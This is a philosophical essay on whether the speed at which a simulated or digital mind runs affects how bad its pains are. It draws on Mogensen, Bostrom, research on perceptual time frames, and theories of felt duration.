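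The defender might say that the number of runs determines how many people suffer, while the computation determines how much each of them suffers. This is consistent, and the equal-value claim concerns only how good each life is for the person who lives it. But this distinction doesn't follow from the Turing machine model. It may also fail, because Bostrom leaves open whether one person could have two indistinguishable experiences at once. That person might then have twice as much pain without feeling any difference.

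### How much pain is in a single run?

Bostrom asks when one experience becomes two by imagining a conscious computer made of copper wires. Engineers slide a thin sheet of insulation along the middle of every wire and other component. No current was crossing the middle, so each half carries on as before. But current could previously have flowed around a blockage by crossing to the other half. Now it can't, and the two halves could respond independently to different inputs. Bostrom concludes that there are now two computers and two streams of experience.

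Doubling the number of operations does not have this effect. If the engineers duplicate each logic gate, one of the computer's simplest components, but join the outputs of each pair before the signal moves on, the computer performs twice as many operations. Bostrom denies that it has twice as much experience, because the work of a single gate is far too simple to produce any. This is another reason not to measure pain by counting operations. The duplicate gates work at the same time, so the number of successive steps stays the same. But the engineers could instead add steps by making each gate repeat its operation before passing on the result, and it would be odd if that doubled the pain when duplicating the gates did not.

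Bostrom also argues that the amount of experience can be fractional. A computer whose gates give the right output only 99 per cent of the time could, on a lucky run, get every output right and go through the same sequence of states as a reliable computer. If the gates become less and less reliable, their outputs are eventually completely random, and a perfect run is just a coincidence that resembles the program. It would be arbitrary to pick a precise point at which all the experience vanishes, so Bostrom suggests that the amount falls gradually. A pain could then shrink from 1 unit to 0.3 units without feeling any different.

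If this is right, going through the same states in the same order does not guarantee the same amount of pain, even when the pain has the same character and lasts equally long. The equal-value claim could still be true, because Simone's fast and slow runs might be equally reliable, but their matching states would not be enough to show it. Someone who thinks objective duration matters could also use the idea of amount to explain how a slow run might contain more pain than a fast one without feeling worse at any moment.

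One possible reply draws on the insulated computer, whose halves produce two experiences because they can work independently. Slowing a computer down does not create a second system that could have received different inputs, so a slow run does not contain two pains where the fast run contained one. An advocate of the objective-duration view can agree, because on that view the slow run contains one pain that lasts longer, and counting pains does not show whether a longer one is worse.

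Defenders of the equal-value claim could use an argument from Tomasik. In *Which computations do I care about*, he argues that doubling the thickness of an electronic brain's wires would not matter if the brain still ran the same algorithm. A slow step might be like a thick wire, taking up more time instead of more space. If we can ignore a run's size, perhaps we can also ignore its duration, while still counting every run.

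People do not normally treat size and length alike, although the comparison is appealing. They think a headache is worse if it lasts longer, but not if the person has a larger brain. A defender of the equal-value claim has to say that a longer headache is worse only because more happens in it. Someone who already accepts the claim will find that easy to believe, but the argument from computation was meant to establish that speed makes no difference, so it cannot assume this.

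## Does a slower run really contain a longer experience?

The case of Simone and her copies assumes that a run lasting decades contains decades of experience. But if slowing the computer adds only idle time, the experiences in slow and fast runs could take up the same amount of clock time. Someone who thinks clock time matters could then agree that the runs are equally good or bad.

### Waiting between steps

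A commenter who discussed Simone's case with Mogensen online raised this possibility by describing how processors work. At each tick of a processor's clock, signals pass through its circuits and settle into a new pattern, and the processor waits for the next tick. Lowering the clock speed makes the wait longer but doesn't slow the signals, apart from small effects of changes in temperature or voltage. The commenter thought the length of the wait was morally irrelevant, just as it doesn't matter in itself how long a person is unconscious.

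Suppose that a trillion steps produce one hour of Simone's life, and that signals are moving for 0.2 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in each step. The operators try two clock speeds:

| Time from tick to tick | Length of run | Time active | Time waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 nanoseconds | 250 seconds | 200 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 1 millisecond | about 32 years | 200 seconds | about 32 years |

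If the copies have experiences only while signals are moving, both runs contain 200 seconds of experience. A headache that takes up half of Simone's hour takes up 100 seconds in each run. The objective-duration view then gives both runs the same total, so people who judge them equally bad have no reason to prefer the felt-duration view.

Mogensen assumes that the clock time filled by a copy's experiences changes greatly with the speed of the run. In an endnote, he concedes that someone might reject this assumption if consciousness comes in brief bursts with gaps between them.

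The objection applies only when the operators change the wait. They could instead speed up a run by installing a processor whose signals settle faster. If each step needed only 0.1 nanoseconds of activity, the hour would contain 100 seconds of experience, and the pains in it would be half as bad on the objective-duration view. The objection doesn't apply to St. Jules's two brains either, because signals in the faster brain travel twice as fast.

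It also leaves out Simone, though the equal-value claim covers her life too. If she was conscious throughout her hour, she had 3,600 seconds of experience, 18 times as much as either copy. A defender of objective duration could treat all three as equal only if Simone's experience also had gaps that left her conscious for just 200 seconds of the hour.

### A simulation paused for a year

Suppose the operators pause the 250-second run in the middle of a headache and restart it a year later. The copy notices nothing, and few people would say that her headache lasted a year longer. Now suppose they spread the same pause evenly over the run, adding about 32 microseconds to the wait after each of the trillion steps. The processor's total active time and total idle time are the same as with the single pause. It would be strange if dividing the pause made the headache a year longer.

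That reasoning suggests that a slow clock doesn't prolong pain, but someone could start by judging that it does. While a processor waits, it still holds the pattern that the last step produced. Perhaps this pattern sustains the experience until the next step, as a screen keeps showing one image until another replaces it. If so, a slow run contains a longer experience, and pausing a simulation during a headache prolongs the headache.

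Another commenter's example of a very simple mind helps to separate the two pictures. The mind is conscious in state 1 and unconscious in state 0, and originally goes through the states 0, 1, 0, 1. There are two ways to make it take twice as long:

| | Sequence | Conscious moments |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 1 0 1 | 2 |
| Hold each state for longer | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 4 |
| Add empty states | 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 2 |

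Lowering a processor's clock speed could be like either of these changes. The program is the same in both cases, so we can't tell which by reading it.

If holding a pattern is enough to sustain pain, the operators might prolong a simulated person's headache by saving the simulation to a disk and switching off the computer. Someone who finds that absurd, but still thinks a held pattern can sustain pain, has to explain why it does so in a waiting processor but not on a disk.

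A difficulty for the view that experience requires activity is that a step of 0.2 nanoseconds seems far too short to contain any experience. Pruss (2025), in *Consciousness and the open future*, finds it plausible that a human pain must last some minimum time. If a copy's shortest pain takes millions of steps, the pain belongs to the whole series, and it is unclear whether its length includes the waits between steps. The length of a football match is ambiguous in a similar way, since a match has 90 minutes of play but, with a 15-minute half-time, ends at least 105 minutes after it starts.

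### Does human experience come in frames?

If human experience has gaps too, Simone's case looks more like her copies'. The main evidence for such gaps comes from experiments on vision. Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020) review this research in *All in Good Time* and argue that the brain processes information continuously and unconsciously for a substantial period before each conscious percept.

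In *Feature integration within discrete time windows* (2019), Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog showed participants a vertical line, followed by pairs of lines further and further from the centre, which looked like two streams moving apart. When they shifted the lower half of one line slightly to the left or right, participants saw the same shift all along the stream. When two lines had opposite shifts, the shifts could cancel out. Participants then couldn't report either shift separately, even when they knew about the display and were trying to.

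One version had three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The first two cancelled out, but people could still report the third, which came only 160 milliseconds after the second. If the brain blended events just because they were close together in time, the second and third shifts should have blended more readily than the first and second.

The researchers concluded that the brain combines information within separate windows of time, and that the third shift fell into a new window. When they removed the first shift, people could report the shifts at 330 and 490 milliseconds separately, even when these went in opposite directions. This suggests that the first window opens when the display begins, not when the first shift appears. The windows lasted between 290 and 450 milliseconds, depending on the person.

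Other researchers doubt that these windows are frames of consciousness. In a 2022 review for the science magazine Inference, the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen argues that about ten percepts a second is more plausible than two. He suggests that people may briefly experience each shift, but that later events can overwrite the experience while the brain is still storing it in memory.

The psychologist Peter White rejects both estimates in an October 2022 letter to Inference. He notes that 450 milliseconds was the longest window for any participant, while the average was about 370. In other tasks, people can combine letters into a word if they appear within 80 milliseconds, and can combine some patterns of dots over as long as 500 milliseconds. White concludes that many brain processes combine information over different periods, and that their results enter consciousness piecemeal. Against VanRullen's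 ten percepts a second, he argues that brain rhythms explain only about 10 to 20 per cent of the variation in what people perceive, so perception never stops between the supposed frames.

In an earlier, more cautious review, *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?* (2018), White found that the evidence did not consistently support any particular frame length, but did not consider the idea of frames refuted.

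Newer studies have not settled the dispute. Singhal and Srinivasan (2025), in *Deciphering temporal scales of visual awareness*, used images flickering at four rates to suppress 48 people's awareness of other images. They reasoned that if awareness works on several timescales, different rates should disrupt different tasks, and they present their results as evidence that it does. That fits White's view better than it fits the idea of a single frame rate.

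In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) recorded electrical brain activity from 18 people watching a similar display of moving lines. They detected signs of a shift about 200 milliseconds after it appeared, even when people couldn't perceive it separately. A different pattern, about 400 to 600 milliseconds after the display began, was related to whether people reported the shift correctly. The results fit the idea that a long unconscious stage comes before the conscious percept. But the researchers say they cannot infer exactly when the percept occurs, and that the later activity may reflect decision-making.

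Even if experience comes in frames, there may be no gaps between them. Mogensen compares consciousness to a liquid crystal display, which can change its image suddenly without going dark. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016), in *Time Slices*, similarly describe a digital watch that displays the same minute until the next one begins. They acknowledge that experiments cannot show whether a percept lasts until the next one replaces it or vanishes at once and leaves a period with no perception. Mogensen therefore thinks Herzog and colleagues went beyond their evidence when they wrote of gaps between percepts in 2020.

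These are also experiments on vision. Pain might follow a different pattern, especially if White is right that different processes work on different timescales.

### Felt duration as a number of frames

Even without gaps, the number of frames could affect how bad a pain is if having more of them makes the pain feel longer. The biologist Karl Ernst von Baer suggested in the nineteenth century that we measure time by the speed of our frames. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme has developed a modern version, the quantum theory of felt duration.

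The theory tries to explain why a party can seem to fly by although everyone there seems to talk at a normal speed. Merino-Rajme (2015) explains in *Featured Philosop-her* that experience consists of short stretches, or quanta, each of which feels like a tightly unified whole, such as hearing the "ding-dong" of a doorbell. The mind forms an impression of how many quanta it has noticed, and this impression determines how long the party feels. An enjoyable party takes up so much attention that the person notices fewer quanta. During a boring film, attention drifts, the person notices more quanta, and the film seems longer.

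If felt duration depends on noticing quanta, it looks like a poor measure of suffering. Suppose someone's toothache has the same intensity and the same number of quanta on two evenings, but she notices fewer of them on one evening. She would be undercounting her pain, much as the woman who thought her six minutes of pain lasted five was underestimating hers. It is hard to see why that would make the toothache less bad.

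Mogensen suggests a version in which felt duration depends on the number of frames, whether or not people notice them. He thinks people are probably unaware of individual frames, but could still tell when their frames sped up because they would see details that normally blur together, such as a flying insect's small changes of course. He also cites an experiment by Mioni and colleagues, who used weak electrical currents to speed up or slow down a brain rhythm that may be related to the frame rate. This lengthened or shortened people's judgements of how long a stimulus lasted, but judgements about a stimulus may not show a change in felt duration.

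On either version of the theory, every run of Simone's life feels equally long, because each copy has the same frames and notices the same number of them. This doesn't explain why the number of frames should affect how bad a pain is. Someone might answer that frames of pain are the basic units that make up longer pains, so more of them must mean more pain.

But Mogensen's problem about continuous minds arises here too, most clearly when we compare such a mind, which has no frames, with a human. Suppose a human has 20 frames a second. If an unbroken period of pain in the continuous mind counts as one experience, eight hours of it would be as bad as one human frame, or a twentieth of a second, of equally intense pain. If the period contains infinitely many experiences, one second of it would be worse than a human lifetime of equally intense pain.

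So people who count frames need to explain why dividing a pain into more frames makes it worse. One possible explanation is that a mind with faster frames feels more of the pain's ups and downs. Suppose the signals behind a pain alternate rapidly between intensities of 2 and 8. A mind with slow frames might feel only the average, 5, while a mind with fast frames feels both levels. Some philosophers think that a pain's badness rises faster than its intensity. If badness is the square of intensity, the pain's average badness is (4 + 64)/2 = 34 for the fast mind and 5² = 25 for the slow one.

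Mogensen calls the assumption about averaging pure conjecture. Even if it is correct, this explanation doesn't apply to a uniform pain, which has no ups and downs to reveal.

### How much worse could faster frames make a pain?

Mogensen's other explanation would apply to uniform pains too. Suppose people are conscious only in brief bursts, which come closer together when time seems to slow down but each last as long as before. Pain would then fill more of each minute.

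People might not notice the gaps between bursts of pain. An experience of a round, red patch is not itself round or red, so an experience of something continuous might not be continuous. Each burst could represent the state of the body over the last few moments. Successive bursts would then represent overlapping periods, so the pain would seem unbroken.

Let each burst last x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds. Pain then fills this share of the time:

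x / (x + y)

If the bursts come k times as often without getting shorter, the share becomes:

k · x / (x + y)

It cannot be more than 1, because pain cannot fill more than all of the time. So k can be at most:

(x + y) / x = 1 + y/x

No further increase in the frame rate can make the pain worse on this model. With bursts of 30 milliseconds and gaps of 70, the limit is about 3.3:

| Bursts per second | Length of gap | Share of time in pain | Badness compared with normal |
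|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 milliseconds | 30% | 1 |
| 20 | 20 milliseconds | 60% | 2 |
| 33.3 | none | 100% | 3.3 |

Nobody knows the real values of x and y, or whether the gaps exist. Mogensen also knows of no reason to think that bursts stay the same length as they become more frequent. If they shrank in proportion, 20 bursts a second would last 15 milliseconds each, and pain would still fill 30 per cent of the time.

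The limit seriously challenges the idea that a digital mind's pain could be millions of times worse than a human pain of the same intensity and clock length. If bursts last equally long in both minds, the digital mind's pain could be that much worse only if humans were conscious for less than a millionth of their waking lives.

Gaps in consciousness also affect how the runs of Simone's life compare. If she is conscious for 30 milliseconds in every 100, her 80 years contain 24 years of experience. A run that takes 40 years or 200 years could contain the same 24 years, with shorter or longer gaps. A run that takes an hour could not, and its bursts would have to be much shorter for the same number to fit. On the objective-duration view, the 40-year and 200-year copies could therefore have as much experience as Simone, but the one-hour copy could not.

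The limit is much higher for two runs on the same processor. In the 32-year run, the processor is active for only 0.2 nanoseconds in every millisecond, or one five-millionth of the time. If the copy is conscious only while signals are moving, a faster clock could give her up to five million times as much pain per clock hour, but the run would finish sooner, so her total pain would stay the same.

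Mogensen's most important objection is that the gap model doesn't support the felt-duration view. If faster bursts make a pain worse, they do so by filling more clock time with pain. The model is only a reason to think that people measure a pain's objective duration wrongly when they include the gaps.

### What if frames take no time?

Michael St. Jules pointed out that the limit applies only if the bursts have some length. If they are instantaneous, with gaps between them, there is always room for more. Such bursts, like Pruss's instantaneous pieces of pleasure, would add up to no clock time, so on the objective-duration view even a lifetime of agony would not be bad at all. St. Jules thought we should count the bursts instead, so twice as many would mean twice as much pain.

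Mogensen agreed that he had been assuming the bursts had some length. He suggested that the objection might reflect a more general puzzle about things that have measure zero but still exist. For example, an event can have a probability of zero and still be possible, and such events cause trouble for otherwise plausible principles about how to choose. St. Jules replied that people seem to measure experience by length because they think of consciousness as continuous, and that length is a poor guide if consciousness is really a series of instants.

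If each of Simone's runs contains the same number of instants, counting instants would make them all equal, including the one that takes an hour. St. Jules considered placing an instant at each neuron firing, but a firing takes time, and there may be no obvious moment within it to choose. Counting computational steps raises a similar problem about which events to count.

In *Experience and Time*, Builes and Impagnatiello discuss other reasons to think that experiences must take time. Many philosophers find it hard to conceive of a person who exists for a single instant, in intense pain. The brain processes that underlie experience also take time, so the experiences plausibly do too.

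Builes and Impagnatiello argue that our basic experiences have no minimum length. They imagine two identical people in separate rooms, looking at identical red walls. Just after noon, a bomb destroys one of the rooms. It seems that both people were conscious at noon, since nothing had yet gone differently for them. So whether a person is conscious at noon cannot depend entirely on experiences that continue past noon.

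Suppose that every basic experience lasts at least some minimum time L. If someone is conscious at noon because of an experience that does not continue past noon, that experience began at least L earlier. She was therefore conscious at that earlier time, and by the same reasoning she was conscious L before that, and so on without end. Builes and Impagnatiello conclude that a minimum is absurd, because it would mean that everyone who is conscious now has been conscious for an infinite time.

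Pruss instead accepts that a pain has to last for some minimum time. On that assumption, whether someone is in pain halfway through that time depends on whether her brain survives the other half. He uses this to argue against the view that there are no facts yet about how chance events will turn out.

Rejecting a minimum length for experience makes instantaneous experiences easier to accept, but it doesn't show that there are gaps between them. A continuous stream of consciousness could also lack a shortest part.

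If some minds are continuous and others consist of separate instants, their pains are hard to compare. St. Jules, who doesn't believe in objective moral facts, thought there would be no fact about how to weigh them against each other. He was tempted to compare minds by the length of their experiences first and count instants only to break ties, though this would make a second of continuous pain worse than any number of instants of equally intense pain.

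## If speed makes no difference, is felt duration the reason?

The second step of the argument is that the felt-duration view best explains the equal-value claim, which holds that every run of Simone's life is equally good or bad for the person who lives it. Mogensen grants the equal-value claim for the sake of argument. But felt duration is only one of many things that stay the same when the operators change the speed, so we cannot tell from the runs which of them matters.

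### What else stays the same?

Every run reproduces the same neural activity in the same order, so anything that depends only on that activity is the same in every run. If Simone had 1,000 thoughts during a headache, each of her copies has 1,000 too. Each copy has the same number of frames of pain, if experience comes in frames, and wishes the same number of times that the pain would stop. If Simone watched her kitchen clock go from two to three during the headache, each copy seems to watch a clock do the same, even in a run that takes less than an hour.

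A single formula covers all these candidates. As before, let s be a point in Simone's original life, v(s) how good or bad she feels at that point, and L the length of her life. Let w(s) be any weight that depends on what is happening at that point in her life but not on the speed of the run:

total = ∫₀ᴸ v(s) · w(s) ds

The weight could be the number of thoughts Simone has per minute, the number of frames per minute, or how slowly time seems to pass for her. It could also always be 1, which means timing her pains by the clocks she sees. Each choice gives a different theory of what makes a long pain bad, but they all imply that speed makes no difference.

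The theories disagree about events within a life. Suppose Simone has two equally intense headaches, each an hour long by the clocks she sees. She has one at home and the other in a waiting room, where the hour feels like 90 minutes. The second headache is 50 per cent worse if felt time is the right weight, but the two are equally bad if the weight is always 1. Comparing runs at different speeds cannot settle which theory is right, because on both theories a fast copy's waiting-room headache is exactly as bad as Simone's.

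A defender could reply that a good explanation must also cover cases in which speed stays the same. This requirement rules out some candidates, such as measuring pain by counting thoughts. The mind with almost no memory presumably has no thoughts, so on that measure neither one second of pain nor two would be bad for it. But felt duration, frames and computational steps can all explain why its longer pain is worse. To choose between them, the defender needs a reason that does not come from the runs.

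### Speeding up thought but not pain

Comparing whole runs can't separate the candidates because everything in the simulation speeds up together. A better test would change one thing and leave the rest alone. Programmers might alter Simone's simulation so that she thinks at double speed while her pain and her senses work at their usual speed. Or they might double the number of frames of pain per second and leave her thoughts alone. The table compares four versions of an hour-long headache, assuming 20 frames a second at the original speed:

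| Version | Clock length | Thoughts during the headache | Frames of pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 60 minutes | 1,000 | 72,000 |
| Everything at double speed | 30 minutes | 1,000 | 72,000 |
| Only thought at double speed | 60 minutes | 2,000 | 72,000 |
| Only frames of pain at double speed | 60 minutes | 1,000 | 144,000 |

The equal-value claim covers only the first two versions, because the altered copies no longer have Simone's experiences. Someone who accepts the claim might think that doubling her thoughts makes the headache twice as bad, that doubling the frames does, or that neither makes any difference.

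When only thought speeds up, it matters what the extra thoughts are about. Simone's headache might hurt more if she spent them dreading the pain, or less if they distracted her. To find out whether faster thought matters in itself, we have to keep the intensity of the pain the same. Suppose she does mental arithmetic and gets through twice as many sums. It is hard to see why that would make her headache worse. Yet the people around her would seem to talk and move at half speed, so the headache might well feel longer to her, and one theory of felt duration implies that it would.

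### Why time seems to slow down in an accident

The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips defend versions of this theory, which Mogensen calls cognitivism. They point out that people are aware of their own thinking, imagining and remembering, and of events around them. An event feels longer when more of this mental activity accompanies it.

The main evidence comes from people who have been in serious danger. In the 1970s Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti interviewed survivors of accidents. One, a student whose steering had failed at 60 miles an hour, said "It seemed like five minutes before the car came to a stop", though it took only a few seconds. The student also remembered thinking rapidly and going over lessons from driver's education. Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, reports that of the survivors who had believed they were about to die, 78 per cent described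 a change in the passage of time, almost always a slowing, and 68 per cent described faster thoughts.

If both figures describe the same group, at least 46 per cent of its members reported both changes, but at least 10 per cent noticed a change in time without reporting faster thoughts. Arstila's version of the theory can allow for this more easily than Phillips's. Phillips seems to hold that people are directly aware of their thoughts, while Arstila thinks they learn that their minds have sped up from being able to do things unusually quickly, such as shifting their attention or starting a new action.

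Phillips wants to keep the intuition that an experience lasts as long as the event in it seems to last. This looks impossible for a rock climber whose one-second fall seems to take ten seconds, because her experience would have to continue for nine seconds after she hit the ground. Phillips answers that the fall seems to her to last as long as a great deal of thinking, rather than any number of seconds, and that it really did last that long.

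The same idea explains why survivors often say both that the world slowed down and that their minds sped up. Phillips suggests that people remember roughly how much they normally think, and how much their surroundings normally change, in a second. If the climber did ten seconds' worth of thinking during her fall, she can judge by her thoughts that the fall took ten seconds, or judge by her surroundings that she thought ten times as fast as usual. If she had experienced the world in slow motion, it would be puzzling that she also thought her mind was racing.

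Phillips adds an argument from evolution. A sabre-toothed tiger that only seems to run slowly will arrive just as soon, so the illusion gives nobody extra time to escape. Thinking faster does help, because a person can work out sooner where to hide. Phillips treats the tiger's apparent slowness as a by-product of this faster thinking.

The theory may also apply outside emergencies. Fever, stimulant drugs and repeated clicks tend to make people overestimate how much time has passed. Psychologists often explain this by saying that an internal clock ticks faster, but Phillips suggests that these things might speed up thought instead, and cites an experiment in which clicks made people quicker at arithmetic. The evidence is thin, and as Phillips admits, better performance on a test doesn't always mean faster thinking.

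### Reading a flickering display in free fall

Slow-motion film reveals a hummingbird's wingbeats because the camera takes more pictures per second. In *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) tested whether fear has a similar effect on vision.

The researchers built a wrist-worn display that switched rapidly between digits and their negative images. When the display switches slowly, people can read the digits, but above a certain rate the two images blend into a uniform field. The researchers measured this threshold for 20 people and then set each person's display slightly too fast to read. Participants dropped backwards from a tower and fell 31 metres into a net, trying to read the display during the 2.49-second fall.

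Seven participants also estimated the length of the fall with a stopwatch. Before falling, they watched someone else fall and then imagined falling themselves, which they timed at an average of 2.17 seconds. Afterwards, they remembered their own fall as lasting 2.96 seconds, 36 per cent longer. The researchers calculated that if participants' vision had sped up by the same amount, they should have read the digits with 79 per cent accuracy. They did much worse, and no better than people who took the test on the ground.

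Stetson and colleagues suggest that fear makes people store richer memories, which they later mistake for memories of a longer event. This would fit Lee's view that felt length is largely a matter of how long a pain seems in retrospect.

The experiment does not refute cognitivism, because the researchers did not measure how fast participants were thinking. Arstila and Phillips hold that thought speeds up, not vision, so they would not expect anyone to read the display. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that time seems slow in emergencies because of a faster frame rate, which a supporter of the quantum theory might propose. Mogensen therefore thinks felt duration may consist in different things in different cases.

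In *Slow time perception can be learned*, Buckley (2014) lists four explanations for why time seems to slow under extreme stress. The senses may record more, the brain may sample more of what they record, the brain may process it faster, or memory may store more. Buckley says that Arstila and Phillips reject the first and last explanations and argue mainly for faster processing.

Faster thought and richer memory are hard to tell apart as explanations because the stopwatch estimates and the survivors' reports both came after the danger had passed. They could reflect how long the event felt or only how long people later judged it to be. *The mind's clock in sport* describes a study of novice skydivers by Campbell and Bryant that has the same limitation. The more frightened jumpers later gave longer estimates of the jump, but the more excited ones gave shorter ones. If excitement speeds up thought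 as fear does, cognitivism seems to predict longer estimates in both cases. The memory explanation has a similar problem if exciting jumps also leave rich memories.

### How long does a fast copy's headache feel?

Cognitivism may still be the right account of felt duration. For Simone's copies, it implies that the ratio of thoughts to perceived events is the same at every speed. If 50 thoughts pass through Simone's mind while a kettle boils, then 50 pass through each copy's mind while the same kettle seems to boil.

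Phillips reaches the same conclusion about Speeded-Up Earth, a planet Christopher Peacocke imagined, where everything happens twice as fast as here. Phillips thinks a person there and their counterpart on the real Earth would experience duration exactly the same way, although Peacocke uses the case to argue the opposite. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's upload is different because it watches the real world, where events happen far more slowly than its thoughts.

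Since nothing seems slow to a fast copy, it is unclear what number to use for r, the rate of felt time, in the felt-duration formula. The equal-value claim requires r to double when the speed doubles, but the copy's sense of how fast time is passing doesn't change at all. Take a headache of intensity 1 that lasts an hour for Simone, so that its total is 60. A copy who runs at double speed has the same headache for 30 minutes by the clock:

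| How we set r for the copy | r | Total |
|---|---|---|
| By how slow events seem compared with her thoughts | 1 | 30 × 1 = 30 |
| By how many thoughts she has per clock minute, compared with Simone | 2 | 30 × 2 = 60 |

Only the second method makes the two headaches equally bad. So a cognitivist who wants to explain the equal-value claim has to measure a pain by the amount of thought that accompanies it, rather than by the feeling that time is dragging or flying. That is a reasonable reading of Phillips, who compares the length of an event with the mental activity during it. But it makes felt duration less like a feeling, because the copy can't tell that she is having twice as many thoughts per clock minute as Simone did.

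Amounts of thought are easy to compare across Simone's runs, because each copy's thoughts match hers one for one. Comparing amounts of thought across different kinds of mind is much harder. Mogensen doubts that conscious thought comes in natural units, and likens the problem to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

### Does faster thought make a pain worse?

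Mogensen finds cognitivism plausible as an account of felt duration, but thinks that if it is true, felt duration does not matter in itself. If two pains are equally intense and last equally long by the clock, one is surely no worse just because the person's thoughts, imaginings and memories move faster relative to outside events. Mogensen finds it hard to see why anyone would care about this ratio unless they had already decided that felt duration consists in it.

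He does not deny that thinking can affect pain. Pain can hurt more or less depending on whether people attend to it, expect it to get worse or tend to catastrophize. But these plausibly change the pain's intensity, and the question about duration assumes that intensity stays the same.

The objection also weakens the second step of the argument. Every copy has the same number of thoughts during a headache. If the number of thoughts doesn't affect how bad a headache is, it cannot explain why the copies' headaches are equally bad. Someone who accepts both cognitivism and Mogensen's objection must either find another explanation or give up the equal-value claim.

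One might reply that many things sound unimportant when we describe what they consist in. Pain does when it is described as the firing of neurons, but people don't conclude that pain is unimportant. Mogensen answers that philosophers disagree about whether pain is just events in the brain. Those who think it is might also have a reason to trust the view from the inside, because introspection may give people especially reliable knowledge of their pains. Unlike the neural description of pain, cognitivism keeps the view from the inside, because it explains felt duration in terms of thoughts and perceptions, which people also know from the inside, and more clearly than they know felt duration.

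### More of a person for the pain to happen to

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, D. Kalish's master's thesis in bioethics, gives the fullest reply to Mogensen. Kalish accepts that the speed of some thoughts does not matter to people. When they imagine thinking faster, they picture a racing mind, which seems unrelated to how bad a pain is.

Kalish proposes speeding up a person's thoughts one by one. At first her mind races. At some point the world around her seems to move in slow motion, and Kalish suggests that the speedup has now reached the thoughts that are her, rather than thoughts she has. When those thoughts speed up, more of her goes by in each clock minute.

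Whether this matters depends on how we think about well-being. On what Kalish calls the container view, well-being is what matters, and people are the containers that hold it. On the subject view, people matter first, and well-being is good because it is good for them. Kalish thinks the container view leads naturally to adding up well-being over clock time, while the subject view leads to adding it up over amounts of the subject. Let E(t) be the value of a person's experience at clock time t, and let T(t) be how much of the subject has unfolded by then, so that T′(t) is the rate at which the subject unfolds:

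total on the container view = ∫ E(t) dt

total on the subject view = ∫ E(t) · T′(t) dt

The second formula has the same form as the felt-duration formula, with T′ in place of r. If Simone's headache has a value of −1 per minute for 60 minutes and T′ is 1, the total is −60. In a double-speed run, T′ is 2 and the headache lasts 30 minutes, so the total is again −60. Kalish justifies including T′ on the grounds that the fast copy's pain is no more intense than Simone's, but there is more of the copy for it to happen to in each minute.

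The argument relies on a link between two senses of "happening to". In the first sense, a pain happens to certain thoughts if they register and respond to it. It does not follow that the pain is bad for those thoughts, or worse when there are more of them. Kalish warns that confusing the two senses would make the argument invalid, and suggests only that happiness and relationships matter partly because they happen to someone in the first sense.

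The method for finding the right thoughts also works poorly in Simone's case. It involves looking for the point at which the world seems to slow down, but the world never seems to slow down for her copies, however fast they run. We would have to identify the thoughts in some other situation and assume that they make up the subject in the simulation too.

### Are we our thoughts or our feelings?

Mogensen's main worry about Kalish's proposal was that it might misidentify the subject, since we could just as well be our feelings. Kalish finds it hard to dismiss. A machine that could think but felt nothing would seem hollow, and feelings would still seem to matter if they were all someone had. If Simone is her feelings, doubling only the speed of her thoughts does not create more of her to have the headache.

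One way to reconnect thoughts and feelings is to adopt a higher-order theory of consciousness, on which a mental state becomes conscious only when the mind is aware of being in it. Feelings would then depend on something like thoughts. Kalish is unsure how much this helps, because someone could still use a clock to measure how long the resulting feelings last.

Kalish relies more on the idea that feelings have a rate. If water flows at 10 centimetres per second through a pipe with a cross-section of 2 square centimetres, 200 cubic centimetres pass in ten seconds. If the water moves twice as fast for half as long, the same amount passes. Someone who multiplied the cross-section by the time and ignored the speed would wrongly conclude that the amount had halved. Kalish suspects that adding up experience over clock time involves the same error. A brain that runs at double speed processes the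 same quantity of a hormone in half the time, and perhaps produces the same quantity of experience too.

This analogy would explain the equal-value claim, but feelings may not flow like water. A lamp of constant brightness gives out twice as much light in an hour as in half an hour, so we measure the amount of light by multiplying brightness by time. A uniform pain seems at least as much like the lamp as like the water. We can also catch the water in a bucket and measure it without a clock, whereas Kalish concedes that consciousness has no obvious unit of this kind. The thesis ends with a list of doubts, including that unchanging mental states of different lengths might be a counterexample.

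### Should we treat duration like intensity?

Schukraft's report for Rethink Priorities gives a more direct argument for felt duration, by analogy with intensity. It says we should measure both the duration and the intensity of a pain as the sufferer feels them. Mogensen replied that the analogy only supports measuring the sensation instead of the stimulus, and a clock can measure how long the sensation lasts.

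In a double-speed simulation of Simone, a simulated hot stove touches the copy's hand for half as long as the real one touched Simone's, and the burning sensation also lasts half as long. The copy's pain therefore still counts as half as bad if we measure how long the sensation lasts instead of the stimulus. Mogensen can accept this, since he sees no good reason to believe the equal-value claim. Someone who does believe that claim needs a measure of the sensation that doesn't shrink when the sensation takes less clock time.

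On Schukraft's account, a pain is longer, in the relevant sense, if it contains more subjective moments. Every run contains the same number of these moments, so the account fits the equal-value claim. But measuring felt duration by counting moments may conflict with cognitivism. If Simone's thoughts double in speed but her moments of pain do not, her headache is longer on Phillips's theory but apparently no longer on Schukraft's. The analogy with intensity doesn't settle which of them is right, because it supports only the claim that we should measure duration as the sufferer feels it.

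### What if welfare depends on desires?

Schukraft argues that felt duration matters on every plausible theory of welfare, including theories on which a life goes well when the person gets what they want. People generally want to have pleasant experiences and avoid painful ones, so pains that feel longer would frustrate their desires too.

St. Jules doubts that the rate of experience matters much on theories that base welfare on preferences. People have preferences about how the world turns out, such as St. Jules's example of a wish to get married. On these theories, their welfare depends on whether the world turns out that way, not on how much they experience as it does.

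A theory of this kind could explain, without mentioning felt duration, why some runs are equally good. As Kalish points out, compressing a life leaves the number of satisfied preferences unchanged. But counting preferences may be too simple. Mogensen cites the philosopher Dale Dorsey, who thinks desires matter more when people hold them longer, and Chris Heathwood, who thinks it matters how long a person both wants something and gets it. Their views raise the same question about desires that the runs raise about pain, since a copy in a fast run holds each desire for less time by the clock.

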